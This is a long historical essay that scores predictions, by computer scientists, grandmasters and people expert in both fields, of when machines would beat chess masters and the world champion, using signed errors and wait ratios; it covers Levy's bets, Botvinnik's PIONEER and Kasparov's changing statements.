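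Deep Thought's developers judged its strength realistically but were much too optimistic about when they would finish its successor. Before Deep Thought played Kasparov in 1989, they hoped at best to draw one of the two games, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on machines that recognize text and speech, came closer. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (Kurzweil, 1990) includes a short chapter on the world chess championship. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, published in 1999, he predicted in the book that a computer would defeat the champion by 1998. A computer did so in 1997, which makes the signed error +1 year and the wait ratio 8/7, or 1.14. This date is less reliable than one quoted from the time, because the *Monitor*'s admiring summary appeared two years after the match.

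### Errors as the event came nearer

The table lists the forecasts by date, including Hyatt's 1993 newsgroup guess and a revision that Simon made almost in passing. Simon told Stewart in 1994 that a machine champion would take "40 years, not 10", in effect predicting 1997, since he was counting from his original forecast in 1957.

| Forecaster | Made in | Predicted year | Signed error | Wait ratio |
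| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1957 | 1967 | −30 | 0.25 |
| Douglas Hofstadter | 1979 | never, for a program that only plays chess | – | – |
| Jim Adams | February 1990 | 1994 | −3 | 0.57 |
| Deep Thought team | October 1990 | 1992 | −5 | 0.29 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1990 | 1998 | +1 | 1.14 |
| Robert Hyatt | 1993 | 2015 | +18 | 5.5 |
| Herbert Simon | 1994 | 1997 | 0 | 1.0 |

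The forecasts went from thirty years too early in 1957 to five or less in 1990, but much of that improvement came from the passage of time. The wait ratio, which allows for this, barely improved. Simon and Newell had allowed 25 percent of the time needed, and the builders of Deep Thought allowed 29 percent, even though they could draw on thirty-three more years of experience, a working machine and a measured relation between speed and strength.

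In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. His second forecast, 1997, was exactly right, but he reached it by multiplying the original ten years by four. Multiplying by three would have given 1987, which had already passed, and multiplying by five would have given 2007.

Computer scientists did not come to agree as the event approached. Those who made predictions between 1990 and 1994 gave dates ranging from 1992 to 2015. Hyatt, who knew the technology as well as almost anyone, gave the latest date.

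The Deep Blue team was a little too confident even about the 1996 match. Campbell told Horgan he had gone into it with a strong feeling that the machine would be as good as Kasparov, and Tan said the aim had been to play at about 2800. Deep Blue scored two points out of six, which implies a rating about 120 points below Kasparov's. When Horgan asked afterwards whether it was only a matter of time before Deep Blue won easily, everyone in the room nodded. Hsu thought it could win the next match "even with the same machine", but the team upgraded the machine before the rematch, so his prediction wasn't tested.

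## What grandmasters and champions predicted

Before programs could play a full game, chess players mostly joked about them. Winter's *Chess and Computers* reprints a 1948 passage in which the American master Fred Reinfeld imagined a book called *Robot's 1000 Best Games* and a steel shortage that forced organizers to postpone tournaments. Players also had some grounds for distrusting the engineers. In January 1952 the British master Harry Golombek reported that a designer at a California company claimed its new 500-pound computer could play unbeatable chess. The head of another computer firm offered to bet $1,000 that he could beat it over 20 games. The company declined, saying the defense effort needed the machine too urgently.

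Chess players began making serious forecasts about machine chess in 1963. Unlike Mikhail Botvinnik and David Levy, these players had no careers in computing, so they had to judge the machines as outsiders.

### Chess in 2000

In early 1963 three Soviet grandmasters discussed on Moscow television whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. P. H. Clarke reported their answers in the April issue of the *British Chess Magazine*, and Winter reprints his account. Yuri Averbakh predicted that in about 35 years scientists would be able to design a machine good enough to compete with masters and even grandmasters. Vasily Smyslov, world champion in 1957–58, thought no machine could play better than a man. David Bronstein, who played Botvinnik for the title in 1951, expected separate championships for people and machines by 2000.

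Only Averbakh gave both a date and a level of strength. He predicted that machines would reach grandmaster strength thirty-five years from 1963, in 1998. They reached it in 1988, so his signed error is +10 years and his wait ratio is 35/25, or 1.4. Although the discussion was about the champion, his prediction was about an ordinary grandmaster, who is far weaker. Comparing his date with the champion's defeat would make him look almost perfect, with an error of +1 year and a ratio of 1.03. Nine years passed between Larsen's loss and Kasparov's. If Averbakh had expected a similar interval, his date for the champion's defeat would have been 2007, which is also ten years late.

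It was still a good forecast for 1963. Programs had been able to follow all the rules for only five years, and none had yet played a respectable amateur tournament game. Simon and Newell knew far more about computers, but the milestone they predicted took four times as long as they had allowed.

Smyslov compared chess with music. He argued that neither a mechanical composer nor a mechanical chess player could rival human fantasy. Simon had drawn the opposite conclusion in 1957, when he cited machines that composed music as one reason to expect a machine champion. Smyslov's answer amounts to "never", but he withdrew it in April 2004. He described checking one of his favorite games with a computer and finding one mistake after another, and said, "Yes, the computer can outdo anyone now."

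Bronstein was right, but he had made an easy prediction. Programmers had their own world championship well before 2000, and FIDE kept its titles for people. Having separate championships does not show which champion would win if the two met.

In 1963, the American master I. A. Horowitz and his co-author P. L. Rothenberg wrote in *The Personality of Chess* that a machine would undoubtedly play very skillful chess one day. They expected humans to keep the world championship "for centuries to come" unless a "fantastic superspeed electronic brain" appeared. If we ignore that condition, their forecast was more than 160 years too late, even if "centuries" meant only two. But the condition makes the forecast impossible to score, because anyone in 1963 would have called Deep Blue's speed fantastic. Horowitz and Rothenberg deserve some credit for recognizing that speed could let a machine take the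 title, at a time when most programmers hoped to succeed by imitating human thought. But their talk of centuries suggests they didn't expect such a fast machine any time soon.

In August 1968, the month McCarthy and Levy made their bet, Bobby Fischer answered a reader of his *Boys' Life* column who had asked about the chance of a computer reaching grandmaster strength and possibly becoming world champion. Fischer, who would win the world title four years later, had never played a computer, but he thought one could eventually become champion, since this couldn't be as hard as getting a man on the moon. He added that he hoped it wouldn't happen in his lifetime.

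Fischer had looked at some evidence, and he printed a game that MacHack had won against a human. He called the loser's play a disgrace to the human race but praised the program's finish. He was right that a machine would eventually beat the champion, but his comparison with the moon landing was no help with a date. Astronauts landed on the moon eleven months later, and a machine did not beat the champion until 28 years after that, when Fischer was 54.

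Few dated forecasts by players without a computing career survive from the following twenty years, although players kept competing against the machines. In 1977 the Northwestern program beat the grandmasters Robert Hübner and Michael Stean at blitz, in which each side has only a few minutes for the whole game. Two years later Max Euwe, a former world champion, beat a microcomputer program called Sargon 2.5 in a quick game that lasted about twenty minutes. A spectator who wrote down the moves was struck by how carefully Euwe seemed to be playing.

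### Kasparov before Deep Blue

Kasparov is often said to have ruled out a computer victory over a grandmaster before 2000. The story goes back at least to a 1990 article by Hsu and colleagues, which opens with it. They write that someone at a press conference in Paris in January 1988 asked Kasparov whether a computer would be able to defeat a grandmaster before 2000. He replied "No way" and offered his advice to any grandmaster who was having difficulties.

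Kasparov probably did say something of the kind. Hsu and colleagues cited no newspaper or recording, and no transcript of the press conference seems to have surfaced. They also had an interest in the remark, which made their own machine's victory over Larsen look more impressive. But they were writing less than three years after the event, gave its place and month, and were in touch with Kasparov himself, and the reply fits what he told a magazine in 1989. When Alliot summarized the French edition of the article in October 1990, he wrote that Kasparov "thought" no computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000. Alliot left out Kasparov's offer of advice, which makes the original remark sound more like a boast at a press conference than a considered estimate.

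As a forecast, Kasparov's statement was very poor. Larsen lost to a computer ten months later, so the signed error is at least +12 years. Both events fell in the same calendar year, so the wait ratio has to be calculated in months. Kasparov allowed at least 144 months and the actual wait was 10, a ratio of more than 14, compared with 5.5 for Hyatt.

Larsen's loss didn't make Kasparov more cautious at first. In 1989 Thierry Paunin of the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie* reminded him that Larsen and another top grandmaster, Lajos Portisch, had both lost to computers, and asked whether a computer would one day be world champion. "Ridiculous!" Kasparov said, in Winter's translation. "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" Paunin didn't mention Kasparov's own games against Deep Thought, so the interview probably took place before he played them that October.

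In this answer, Kasparov said that he would never lose to a machine, but he lost a game to Deep Blue in February 1996 and a match in May 1997. He also said that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination, and he asked whether Paunin could picture a machine writing a novel or conducting their interview. A chess match can't settle that second claim, and Kasparov still believed something like it after he lost. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay for The New York Review of Books, he wrote, perhaps fairly, that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is.

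Sports Illustrated's *It's Mind Over Matter, 2-0* (1989) reported that Garry Kasparov had challenged Deep Thought "to protect the human race" and that he thought no one would care about chess anymore if he lost. He therefore had a motive for saying "never" regardless of when a machine was likely to win. He studied 50 of Deep Thought's best games before playing two against it, which suggests that he took the machine more seriously than his words implied.

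Soon after he won, Kasparov took a softer public position than "ridiculous". At Harvard, about ten days later, an IBM representative announced a machine that would examine a billion moves a second. According to a newsgroup report collected in *Deep Thought/Blue in the Early 1990s* (2015), Kasparov replied that computers were not yet a threat to the world champion, and that when they became strong enough to worry him, he would take the time to find a way to deal with them.

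By October 1990 Kasparov had conceded more, telling Hsu and colleagues privately that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He believed the very best players could prepare to exploit a machine's special weaknesses. Unlike "never", this claim specifies a machine's speed, so it can be checked against Kasparov's own results. Deep Blue beat him in 1997 while searching a fifth as many positions a second. It also had more chess knowledge built in than the machine he had in mind in 1990, but extra speed would hardly have weakened it.

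In February 1990 Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion, played an exhibition game against Deep Thought with an hour for each side. Karpov won in 65 moves, but according to Müller and Schaeffer's analysis the machine had a drawn endgame until quite late, when both sides were making mistakes. A grandmaster who was there said that Karpov had not slept for 24 hours on the journey, so the game may have made Deep Thought look stronger than it was.

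In less than three years, Kasparov had raised his predicted limit for machine chess from below every grandmaster to just below the world's two best players. Others seem to have done much the same. Müller and Schaeffer quote Murray Campbell as recalling that people would graph machine ratings and expect them to level off around 2200, then revise that to around 2400 and later 2500.

### Expectations of the two matches

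Larsen is the only player in this group who estimated how many years it would take a machine to beat the champion. In February 1993 he played four games in Copenhagen against a prototype of Deep Blue, winning the first and drawing the rest. He called it nonsense to think that IBM's team could build a machine to beat Kasparov in 1994. "Maybe in twenty more years," he said. He was right about 1994, but Kasparov lost in 1997, so Larsen's estimate of 2013 was 16 years too late, with a wait ratio of 5. Hyatt's guess, made the same year, was 2015, which was two years further off.

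Larsen's own result suggested an earlier date. Scoring 2½ out of 4 implies an advantage of about 90 rating points. His FIDE rating was 2540, so the prototype was playing at around 2450, about 350 points below Kasparov. That gap would have lasted twenty years only if progress had slowed to less than 20 points a year, and machines had been gaining nearly 50 a year since the 1950s. At the old rate, the gap would have closed in about 2000. Four games are a small sample, and they probably understated the machine's strength, because its programmers had limited its search in complex positions to save time. Campbell blamed this limit for its play in the game it lost.

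By 1996, grandmasters had seen evidence on both sides. The Harvard Cup was reassuring, and so was Bronstein. He played regularly in the Aegon tournaments, annual events in The Hague in which people played only machines. Hitech crushed him there in 1990, but he learned from the experience and scored 11½ out of 12 over the 1992 and 1993 tournaments, when he was nearly 70. The machines as a group were doing better. They outscored the humans for the first time in 1993, tied in 1994 and won comfortably in 1995 and 1996, even though the human team was getting stronger. (Müller and Schaeffer warn against reading much into these totals, because the players changed every year.)

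IBM's machine also had a mixed record. *Deep Thought/Blue in the Early 1990s* includes newsgroup reports that the machine beat Judit Polgar, the top-ranked woman player, in 1993 and grandmaster Robert Byrne by 3½–½ in December 1995. But in May 1995 a prototype of Deep Blue finished behind Fritz, a commercial program, at the world computer championship.

Kasparov had lost a five-minute game to Fritz in 1994. According to The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov*, he wrote in his 2017 book *Deep Thinking* that he had predicted a 4–2 win in the 1996 match. He did win 4–2, but he wrote this account of his prediction 21 years after the match.

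Vladimir Kramnik, the future champion, recalls in his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book that he too was sure Kasparov would win both matches and wasn't taking computers too seriously at the time. This is also a memory, but people seldom invent mistaken forecasts for themselves. While helping Kasparov prepare for his 1995 title match, Kramnik had noticed that programs were weak players but good at catching blunders, including some of Kasparov's. That was a fair impression of the software they were using, which ran on far less powerful hardware than Deep Blue did.

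The 1996 result made players even more confident. Kasparov had lost the first game, then studied the machine's weaknesses and won three of the other five. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six in the rematch. He had just won a very strong tournament at Linares, and his rating was a record 2820. Seirawan, who was to provide the live commentary, shared the experts' confidence. After Kasparov won the first game, almost everyone seemed to predict a rout. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster IBM had hired to work on the machine, was one exception. His tests had convinced him that it could play much better than it had in that game, and it won the second game.

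The consensus forecast that Kasparov would score four out of six implies a rating lead of 120 points, which would put Deep Blue at 2700. If about four games in ten end in draws, a player with that lead loses a six-game match about one time in fourteen. If Deep Blue's true strength was 2750, the lead was only 70 points, and Kasparov should have lost about one match in six. The players who named him as the favorite were therefore reasonable to do so, and were probably not far wrong about the machine's strength, but they were too sure of a result that a few bad days could change. Schaeffer and Plaat say that most of the computer chess community didn't expect the machine to win yet either.

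They also think that Kasparov's preparation suffered because he refused to believe that Deep Blue could play much better than commercial programs. He followed the standard advice for beating computers: play slowly, avoid early confrontations and wait for the machine to make positional mistakes. Two weeks after the match, he admitted in *Time* that this had worked perfectly in the first game but in none of the later games. In the second game, the machine passed up a short-term gain for a better position, and Kasparov was so surprised that he hinted that a human had helped it.

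Kasparov still thought he was stronger than Deep Blue after losing to it in 1997. He challenged IBM to a ten-game match later that year, offered to play for a winner-take-all prize and, in a statement reposted in *Deep Blue* (2005), forecast a score of "6-4 in my favor!" IBM never agreed to play, so nobody can score this prediction. It implies an advantage of 70 rating points, compared with 120 for the 4–2 forecast that he remembers making in 1996. By his own estimates, the machine had gained 50 points on him in fifteen months.

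In later years Kasparov dated the turning point earlier. In *Garry Kasparov* (Talks at Google, 2019), he told Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, that it was the first game in 1996. Once a machine could beat the champion in one game, he said, the rest was "a matter of time". He may have sensed this in 1996, but that doesn't fit well with how he prepared for the rematch or with his forecast after it.

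### How common "never" was

Chess players' forecasts were more varied than the popular version of this history suggests. That version portrays the players as in denial. In a typical retelling, on the website Chess Daily News, chess experts claimed for many years before 1997 that computers would never defeat the world champion.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Signed error | Wait ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
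| Yuri Averbakh | 1963 | grandmaster strength by about 1998 | +10 | 1.4 |
| Vasily Smyslov | 1963 | never | – | – |
| I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg | 1963 | not for centuries, without a fantastically fast machine | – | – |
| Bobby Fischer | 1968 | eventually | – | – |
| Garry Kasparov | 1988 | no win over a grandmaster before 2000 | at least +12 | more than 14 |
| Garry Kasparov | 1989 | never | – | – |
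| Bent Larsen | 1993 | champion's defeat in about 2013 | +16 | 5.0 |

Only Smyslov and Kasparov said "never" without a condition, and Kasparov had stopped saying it by the end of 1989, so "not for a long time" summarizes these players' views better than "never". Every dated forecast predicted a machine champion later than one appeared. The table is a collection of famous quotations, so it can't show what most grandmasters believed.

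Other signs suggest that many players took the threat seriously. When Winter published Kasparov's 1989 interview, Bob Meadley, a reader in Australia, wrote in to disagree. He pointed out that some human champions had also been dull players, and that a program might manage with sound technique and no originality. Pierre Nolot doubted that Deep Thought understood strategy at all, but he wrote in 1990 that its development frightened chess players. That year the Dutch grandmaster Hans Ree spent three pages of *New in Chess* angrily objecting to the spread of computers in chess.

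Just before the 1997 rematch, a club player writing in the Los Angeles Times (1997) assumed that a computer might become the best player in the world, and argued that people could still meet on Friday nights to play. Most players of the previous few decades, the writer added, had already lost to cheap programs on ordinary desktop computers. Afflictor's *The Computer Will Be Unbeatable In Five Or 10 Years* quotes Frederic Friedel, a computer chess expert and one of Kasparov's assistants at the match, as predicting in May 1997 that the computer would be unbeatable within five or ten years. That means between 2002 and 2007, which fits Kramnik's defeat in 2006 fairly well.

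## Botvinnik, Levy and Berliner, who had both kinds of expertise

If chess players predicted dates that were too late because they didn't understand computers, and computer scientists predicted dates that were too early because they didn't understand chess, people who understood both should have done better. This section looks at three such people, which is too few to settle the question. Mikhail Botvinnik was world champion for most of the years from 1948 to 1963 and an electrical engineer by profession. David Levy was an International Master who taught programming and later ran a company that wrote chess programs. Hans Berliner won the world championship in correspondence chess, in which players have days to choose each move, and then led the Hitech project at Carnegie Mellon University. Levy made so many forecasts over twenty years that we can also follow how a well-informed person changed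 his mind.

### Botvinnik's machine master

Botvinnik was also an engineer. In 1960 Time called him one of the best in the Soviet Union and reported that he had helped design the turbines for a giant power plant on the Volga. He became interested in computer chess in the 1950s. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, he favored selective search and discussed the subject with Max Euwe on Dutch television in 1958. He later advised a group at a Moscow physics institute whose program played a correspondence match against one from Stanford University, where John McCarthy led the work. Moscow won 3–1 while Botvinnik's book on computer chess was in press, and Botvinnik (1970) added an account of the match in *On the Computer Match*.

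It is harder to establish when he thought a machine would succeed. Botvinnik (1961), in *Men and Machines at the Chessboard*, took up the question very early, but the article is rare and later writers seldom cite it. Botvinnik (1970), in *The Algorithm as a Chess Player*, a chapter of his book, opened by reporting that grandmasters became irritated when anyone asked whether a machine needed to play chess well. They called it idle talk, or said that the answer was far in the future, "perhaps 50 years". Some scholars thought a second-rank machine player would be enough. Botvinnik disagreed with both groups and promised to prove that the machine needed a "higher education".

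The grandmasters' forecast of fifty years is useful evidence because Botvinnik was reporting what his colleagues commonly said, rather than a famous boast. Counted from 1970, the fifty years end in 2020, which is 23 years after a machine beat the champion (a wait ratio of 1.9) and 32 years after machines reached grandmaster strength. But Botvinnik was arguing against these colleagues and may have chosen an extreme version of their view.

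Botvinnik clearly expected machines to master chess, since he spent more than twenty years trying to build one that would. He doesn't seem to have predicted a year. Berliner later listed Botvinnik's failings at length and would probably have included a missed deadline, but he mentions none. Botvinnik's forecast is best read as "eventually", which was right but can't be scored on timing.

Botvinnik was much more specific about the method. A master sees that a knight could reach a strong square in three moves, or that a rook could attack a weak pawn, and checks whether the opponent can prevent it. Botvinnik wanted to turn this habit into rules. He called the path of a piece toward its target a trajectory. His program, PIONEER, was supposed to find the trajectories that mattered in a position, including those of enemy pieces that could interfere, and search only the moves along them. If the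 rules were good enough, the program could choose a move after looking at a few dozen positions instead of the millions a full-width machine needed.

Botvinnik and his team worked on PIONEER through the 1970s and 1980s and published its analysis of selected positions. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Mikhail Botvinnik*, PIONEER never played a complete game in public. In a journal interview that a contributor quoted in a newsgroup discussion of criticisms by Vardi, Botvinnik said the program could not play games because it contained "a lot of errors". He added that it was about 60,000 lines long and that the mathematicians who wrote it did not play chess. They had a computer for sixteen hours a week, on Sundays and at night. One analysis took six or seven hours, so after correcting an error they had to wait a week to test the program again. Two of the four mathematicians had already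 left. Botvinnik still maintained that, errors aside, PIONEER built its tree of variations like a master.

Botvinnik's visitors were not convinced by PIONEER. Friedel (2020) describes a trip to Moscow in 1982 with Ken Thompson, the co-designer of Belle. Botvinnik's team could not show them the computer or the program, but explained how it would find a bishop sacrifice that Botvinnik had played against José Raúl Capablanca in 1938. Thompson then asked about a position from a 1913 game in which Alexander Alekhine had sacrificed his queen to force mate. Friedel had removed one pawn, which made the sacrifice a blunder. Botvinnik noticed and stopped smiling. His programmers applied their method with pencil and paper and announced that PIONEER would definitely find the sacrifice in under two minutes. Friedel published this account 38 years later, and it may have been embellished. If it is even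 roughly accurate, the team was fitting its analysis to famous moves it already knew.

Berliner came to the same conclusion from the published analysis. Hudson (1994) posted an early draft of Berliner's attack as *Berliner paper about Botvinnik*. In 1970 Botvinnik set 60 problems for a future program to solve, but Berliner found only one of them in Botvinnik's 1984 book. (An earlier review from Carnegie Mellon, probably also by Berliner, counted two.) The one he found was a famous endgame study by Richard Réti, with only a king and a pawn on each side. Berliner thought that all the top programs of the time could have solved it in a few seconds. PIONEER's solution covered just 28 positions, as Botvinnik intended, but in one of its lines Black illegally moved his king to a square attacked by a white pawn, and the pawn then captured the king, which is also illegal.

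In 1993 Botvinnik, by then over eighty, published a newer program's analysis of a position from one of Kasparov's games. The analysis gave White at least a draw and possibly a win. It missed a check that would have won for Black at the end of one line, and White could in fact have forced a win by playing differently. Hsu replied to Hudson that the second version of Deep Thought could find the entire win in about a minute and a half.

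Berliner had a personal stake in judging Botvinnik's work, since he complained that research funders took Botvinnik seriously and that this hurt him directly. But Botvinnik's own admission that PIONEER couldn't play games supports Berliner's main point. Slow hardware doesn't fully explain why it couldn't. Berliner writes that Botvinnik refused when the organizers of the 1989 world computer championship offered him a machine a hundred times as fast as his own, and a paid trip to Canada two weeks early to get the program running. That machine would have cut six or seven hours of analysis to about four minutes, close to the pace of a tournament game.

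He was therefore right that machines would master chess but wrong about how. His chess knowledge gave him a detailed idea of what a good program should imitate, and he kept to that idea while the strongest programs improved by other means.

### The bet of August 1968

Levy began with much less confidence in machines than Botvinnik did. A few weeks before he met McCarthy, Levy easily beat a program that Alan Kotok had written in the early 1960s, which was on show at a conference in Edinburgh. McCarthy's group had entered a later version of that program against Moscow, so McCarthy had at least as much reason as Levy to know how weak the programs were.

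Levy and McCarthy met at a workshop on machine intelligence that Donald Michie ran in Edinburgh. After losing to Levy at a party there, McCarthy predicted that a program would beat Levy (not the world champion) within ten years. Levy later told the Computer History Museum that he had thought McCarthy a brilliant scientist who "just doesn't realize how difficult it is to play chess". He offered to bet £500, an arbitrary figure, and didn't expect McCarthy to accept. McCarthy called over to Michie, who asked for half the bet. They shook hands on a deadline of the end of August 1978 but never wrote the terms down.

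Over the next few years, more people bet against Levy. At what he thinks was the following year's workshop, he met Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wanted to bet on five years instead of ten. Levy told him that this would be unfair to Papert, and they bet £250 on the ten-year terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had co-written a chess program called COKO, bet another £250. Around 1974 Michie raised his own share from £250 to £500. He planned to work on a chess program himself, and he made a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped to develop.

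These additions brought the total to £1,250, the figure most accounts give. Levy and Newborn value the original £500 at $1,250, so the first stake is easy to confuse with the final total.

Because the deadline stayed the same, each new bettor made a bolder forecast than the one before. The table scores each forecast against the end of 1989, when a machine first beat Levy in a match.

| Bettor | Date | Stake | Years allowed | Wait ratio |
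| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John McCarthy | 1968 | £250 | 10 | 0.48 |
| Donald Michie | 1968 | £250 | 10 | 0.48 |
| Seymour Papert | about 1969 | £250 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Ed Kozdrowicki | about 1971 | £250 | 7 | 0.39 |
| Donald Michie | about 1974 | £250 more | 4 | 0.27 |

Michie's second stake is the hardest to defend. Levy (1984), in the magazine column *The intelligent gamer*, puts the best programs of 1974 at just above 1600 on the American scale. Levy's own strength on that scale was probably between 2400 and 2500. To catch him in time, a program would have had to gain at least 200 points a year, about four times the usual rate. Michie evidently thought he had ideas good enough to beat that rate. The five years that Papert preferred would have ended in about 1974, with a wait ratio of 0.25, the same as Simon and Newell's.

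### The match with Chess 4.7

In the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy explains that a formal match seemed pointless for most of the ten years, until Northwestern University's Chess 4.5 began doing well in 1977. He played it that April in Pittsburgh and used his knowledge of both chess and programs to win. He had noticed that the program tended to exchange knights in a certain position because this left its opponent with an isolated pawn. Such a pawn is usually a weakness, but in that position it isn't, and the exchange helps the opponent. Levy therefore made a slightly inferior move early on to take the program out of its library of stored openings, and it exchanged knights as he expected.

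In the summer of 1978, five weeks before the deadline, Wolfram Runkel, writing in the German weekly *Die Zeit*, found Levy "no longer as sure of himself" as he had been in 1968 (translated in Friedel 2019, *1978*). Runkel's article gave Levy's rating as 2325 and that of Chess 4.6, an earlier version of his opponent, as 2270. If those ratings were comparable, Levy could expect only 58 percent of the points.

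Levy played the deciding match at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto, in a soundproof glass booth, wearing a tuxedo. He based his plan on how the program searched. It calculated short tactical sequences perfectly but nothing beyond them, so he checked each move for tricks a few moves deep and otherwise prepared advantages that would matter only much later. He overdid this in the first game and nearly lost, but drew. He won the next two. In the fourth he tried a risky opening, and the program "just killed" him, as he told the Computer History Museum. He then went back to his plan and won the fifth.

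That made the score 3½–1½, more than half of the six available points, so they didn't play the sixth game. The 4½–1½ score sometimes reported would require six games.

Estimates of the program's strength vary even more. A score of 3½–1½ implies that Levy was about 150 points better. He thought the difference was larger, because he had taken a needless risk in the fourth game, and in 2005 he agreed with a suggestion that the program's rating was about 2000. In his 1984 column he had rated it only about 1850. A player with that rating would expect less than a quarter of a point from five games against Levy, and the program scored one and a half, so in 1984 he was probably remembering the match as easier than it had been.

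McCarthy paid promptly and sent a friendly letter. He wrote that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him and all the real progress had come from brute force. If brute force was doing better than the approach he had counted on, his forecast had been wrong about the method as well as the date. Michie and Papert also paid, but Kozdrowicki didn't, so Levy collected £1,000.

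### Levy's later forecasts

In 1973, halfway through the bet, Levy also doubted that a computer would earn the International Master title or become world champion, even well after the bet's deadline. Winning the bet five years later hardly supported this longer forecast.

In 1968 the best programs were about 1,000 rating points below Levy, so one of them had to gain about 100 points a year to beat him by 1978. Anyone who expected slower progress should have taken his side of the bet. That includes someone who expected 90 points a year, and so a machine rated 2800 in about 1983, as well as someone who expected 20 points a year, and so the same rating in about 2037. Both would have won £1,250. Machines actually gained about 50 points a year, so Levy won, but there was still a machine champion before the end of the century.

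Levy had begun to change his mind before he won. In an interview with *Omni* magazine that Afflictor dates to 1979, he traced the change to the first world computer championship, held in Stockholm in 1974. While commentating on a game there, he told the audience that he would be very surprised if an American program sacrificed a piece for a lasting positional advantage, and it then did so. This impressed him because programs normally gave up material only when they could calculate a concrete return. He still happily accepted Michie's extra £250 at about this time. He was right to, because an impressive move was a reason to think that machines might eventually be very strong, but not that one would gain 800 points in four years.

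In July 1978 he told *Die Zeit* that he would make a new bet against computers for only two years, or three at most. He also thought it possible that in ten years, "when good chess strategists can program computers", they would be able to beat the world champion. Scored as a forecast of 1988, this has a signed error of −9 years and a wait ratio of 0.53, which is a little harsh because he said only that it was possible. Still, in five years he had gone from treating the idea as science fiction to suggesting a date that was too early. He also expected the breakthrough to come from people like himself, who understood both subjects, but Deep Blue came from a team of engineers with a grandmaster's help.

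Levy then won the match and became bolder. Levy recalled that early in 1979 the computer scientist Dan McCracken suggested he surely wouldn't make another bet. Levy replied, "Why not?" and bet $1,000 that he would remain unbeaten for five more years, about twice as long as he had been willing to risk the previous summer. The only new evidence was one match, which he had won 3½–1½ against a program that nearly beat him in the first game and did beat him in the fourth.

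In the *Omni* interview, Levy also explained how a computer would become world champion "in due course". He thought computers would almost inevitably be a hundred thousand or even a million times faster within a decade, and that sheer computing power would beat the best players in the world. He didn't want this to happen, and would have preferred a program that looked at a few moves intelligently, which was what Botvinnik was trying to write and what McCarthy had hoped for. But he didn't let his preference affect his forecast, and he was right about the method when many better-known people were wrong.

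Levy's estimate of future computer speed was far too high. He said that the top programs looked at up to two million positions per move, or about 11,000 a second at three minutes a move. The hundred-thousand-fold increase he expected would have raised that to more than a billion a second, and even Deep Blue reached less than a fifth of that in 1997. By the usual rule for converting speed into strength, such an increase would have added nearly 1,300 rating points, lifting a program rated 2000 far above any human by 1989. His estimate therefore implied that a machine would beat the champion within about ten years, but he said only that this would happen "in due course".

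When the five-year second bet ended in 1984, Levy played Cray Blitz, the reigning computer world champion. He trained seriously with Danny Kopec, another International Master, and they developed his waiting strategy further. He won 4–0, although he thinks one game may have been a forfeit after a hardware fault. He made no more bets, because he had seen from Belle's progress that his luck would run out. He still wanted to be a target, so he offered $1,000 for the first program to beat him in a match, and *Omni* added $4,000.

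In November 1984, he predicted in his column that a program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game before the magazine's twentieth anniversary, in 1994. He called this sticking his neck out. The prediction came true six years before the deadline, when Bent Larsen lost to Deep Thought in 1988. It was much more cautious than his 1978 statement to *Die Zeit* that a machine might beat the world champion within ten years, even though machines had since become several hundred rating points stronger.

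The ratings in the same column supported an earlier date. Levy listed the best programs at just above 1600 in 1974, around 1850 in 1978 and 2203 in September 1983, a gain of about 67 points a year. At that rate, a program would have reached 2500, the rating he gave for most grandmasters, in early 1988, and Bobby Fischer's 2780 in 1992. A program rated below 2500 can also win a single game against a grandmaster. Levy turned to extrapolation in 1986, and he answered a survey of players and programmers in 1989.

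Levy's last match was against Deep Thought, in London at the end of 1989. He says he predicted that he would lose 4–0, and he did. Based on ratings alone, he might have been expected to score a point or so, but he had stopped playing competitively in 1978 and knew how rusty he was. This was his most precise forecast, and it covered only a few weeks.

| Levy's forecast | Made in | Signed error | Wait ratio |
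| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No program will beat him by August 1978 | 1968 | none: right | – |
| No International Master title before 2000 | 1973 | at least +12 | at least 1.8 |
| An electronic champion is only science fiction | 1973 | – | – |
| Champion's defeat possible by 1988 | July 1978 | −9 | 0.53 |
| No program will beat him in the next five years | 1979 | none: right | – |
| A computer champion "in due course" | about 1979 | – | – |
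| A tournament win over a grandmaster by 1994 | 1984 | +6 | 2.5 |

(Deep Thought was strong enough for the title by 1988.)

Levy won both of his bets, so his record looks better if we count only the forecasts that had money on them. He was better placed to judge the bets, because each covered a fixed number of years and depended on his own play and on programs he watched at tournaments every year. He said he usually bet only when he thought he would win. To forecast when a machine would beat the world champion, he had to judge how long the growth in computing would last and how much it would help against the best player alive. He had no comparable experience of that, and his forecasts were first too late, then too early, then too late again. The bets also made him famous, and he told the museum that the publicity was very good for his career, so after 1978 he had reasons to issue challenges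 besides his confidence in winning.

### Berliner's three years

Hans Berliner had the strongest claim to both kinds of expertise. He had written a chess program called J. Biit by about 1969 and earned his doctorate with a program that analyzed chess tactics. Levy reports that Berliner's backgammon program beat the reigning world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven games to one in a match in July 1979. Berliner admitted that the program had been luckier with the dice.

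Berliner's best-known forecast about chess is also the least reliable in this group. A February 1989 report said he predicted success within three years, but it also credited him with Deep Thought, which was built by Hsu's rival team at the same university. If "success" meant the champion's defeat, the predicted year was 1992, with a signed error of −5 years and a wait ratio of 3/8, or 0.38. But a reporter who confused the two machines may also have confused the people, and in 1990 Hsu's team gave 1992 as the date it hoped for. Without Berliner's exact words, we can't be sure that he made the forecast or that he was talking about the champion. The date is plausible for a programmer whose machine had just beaten a grandmaster, but it deserves little weight in any average.

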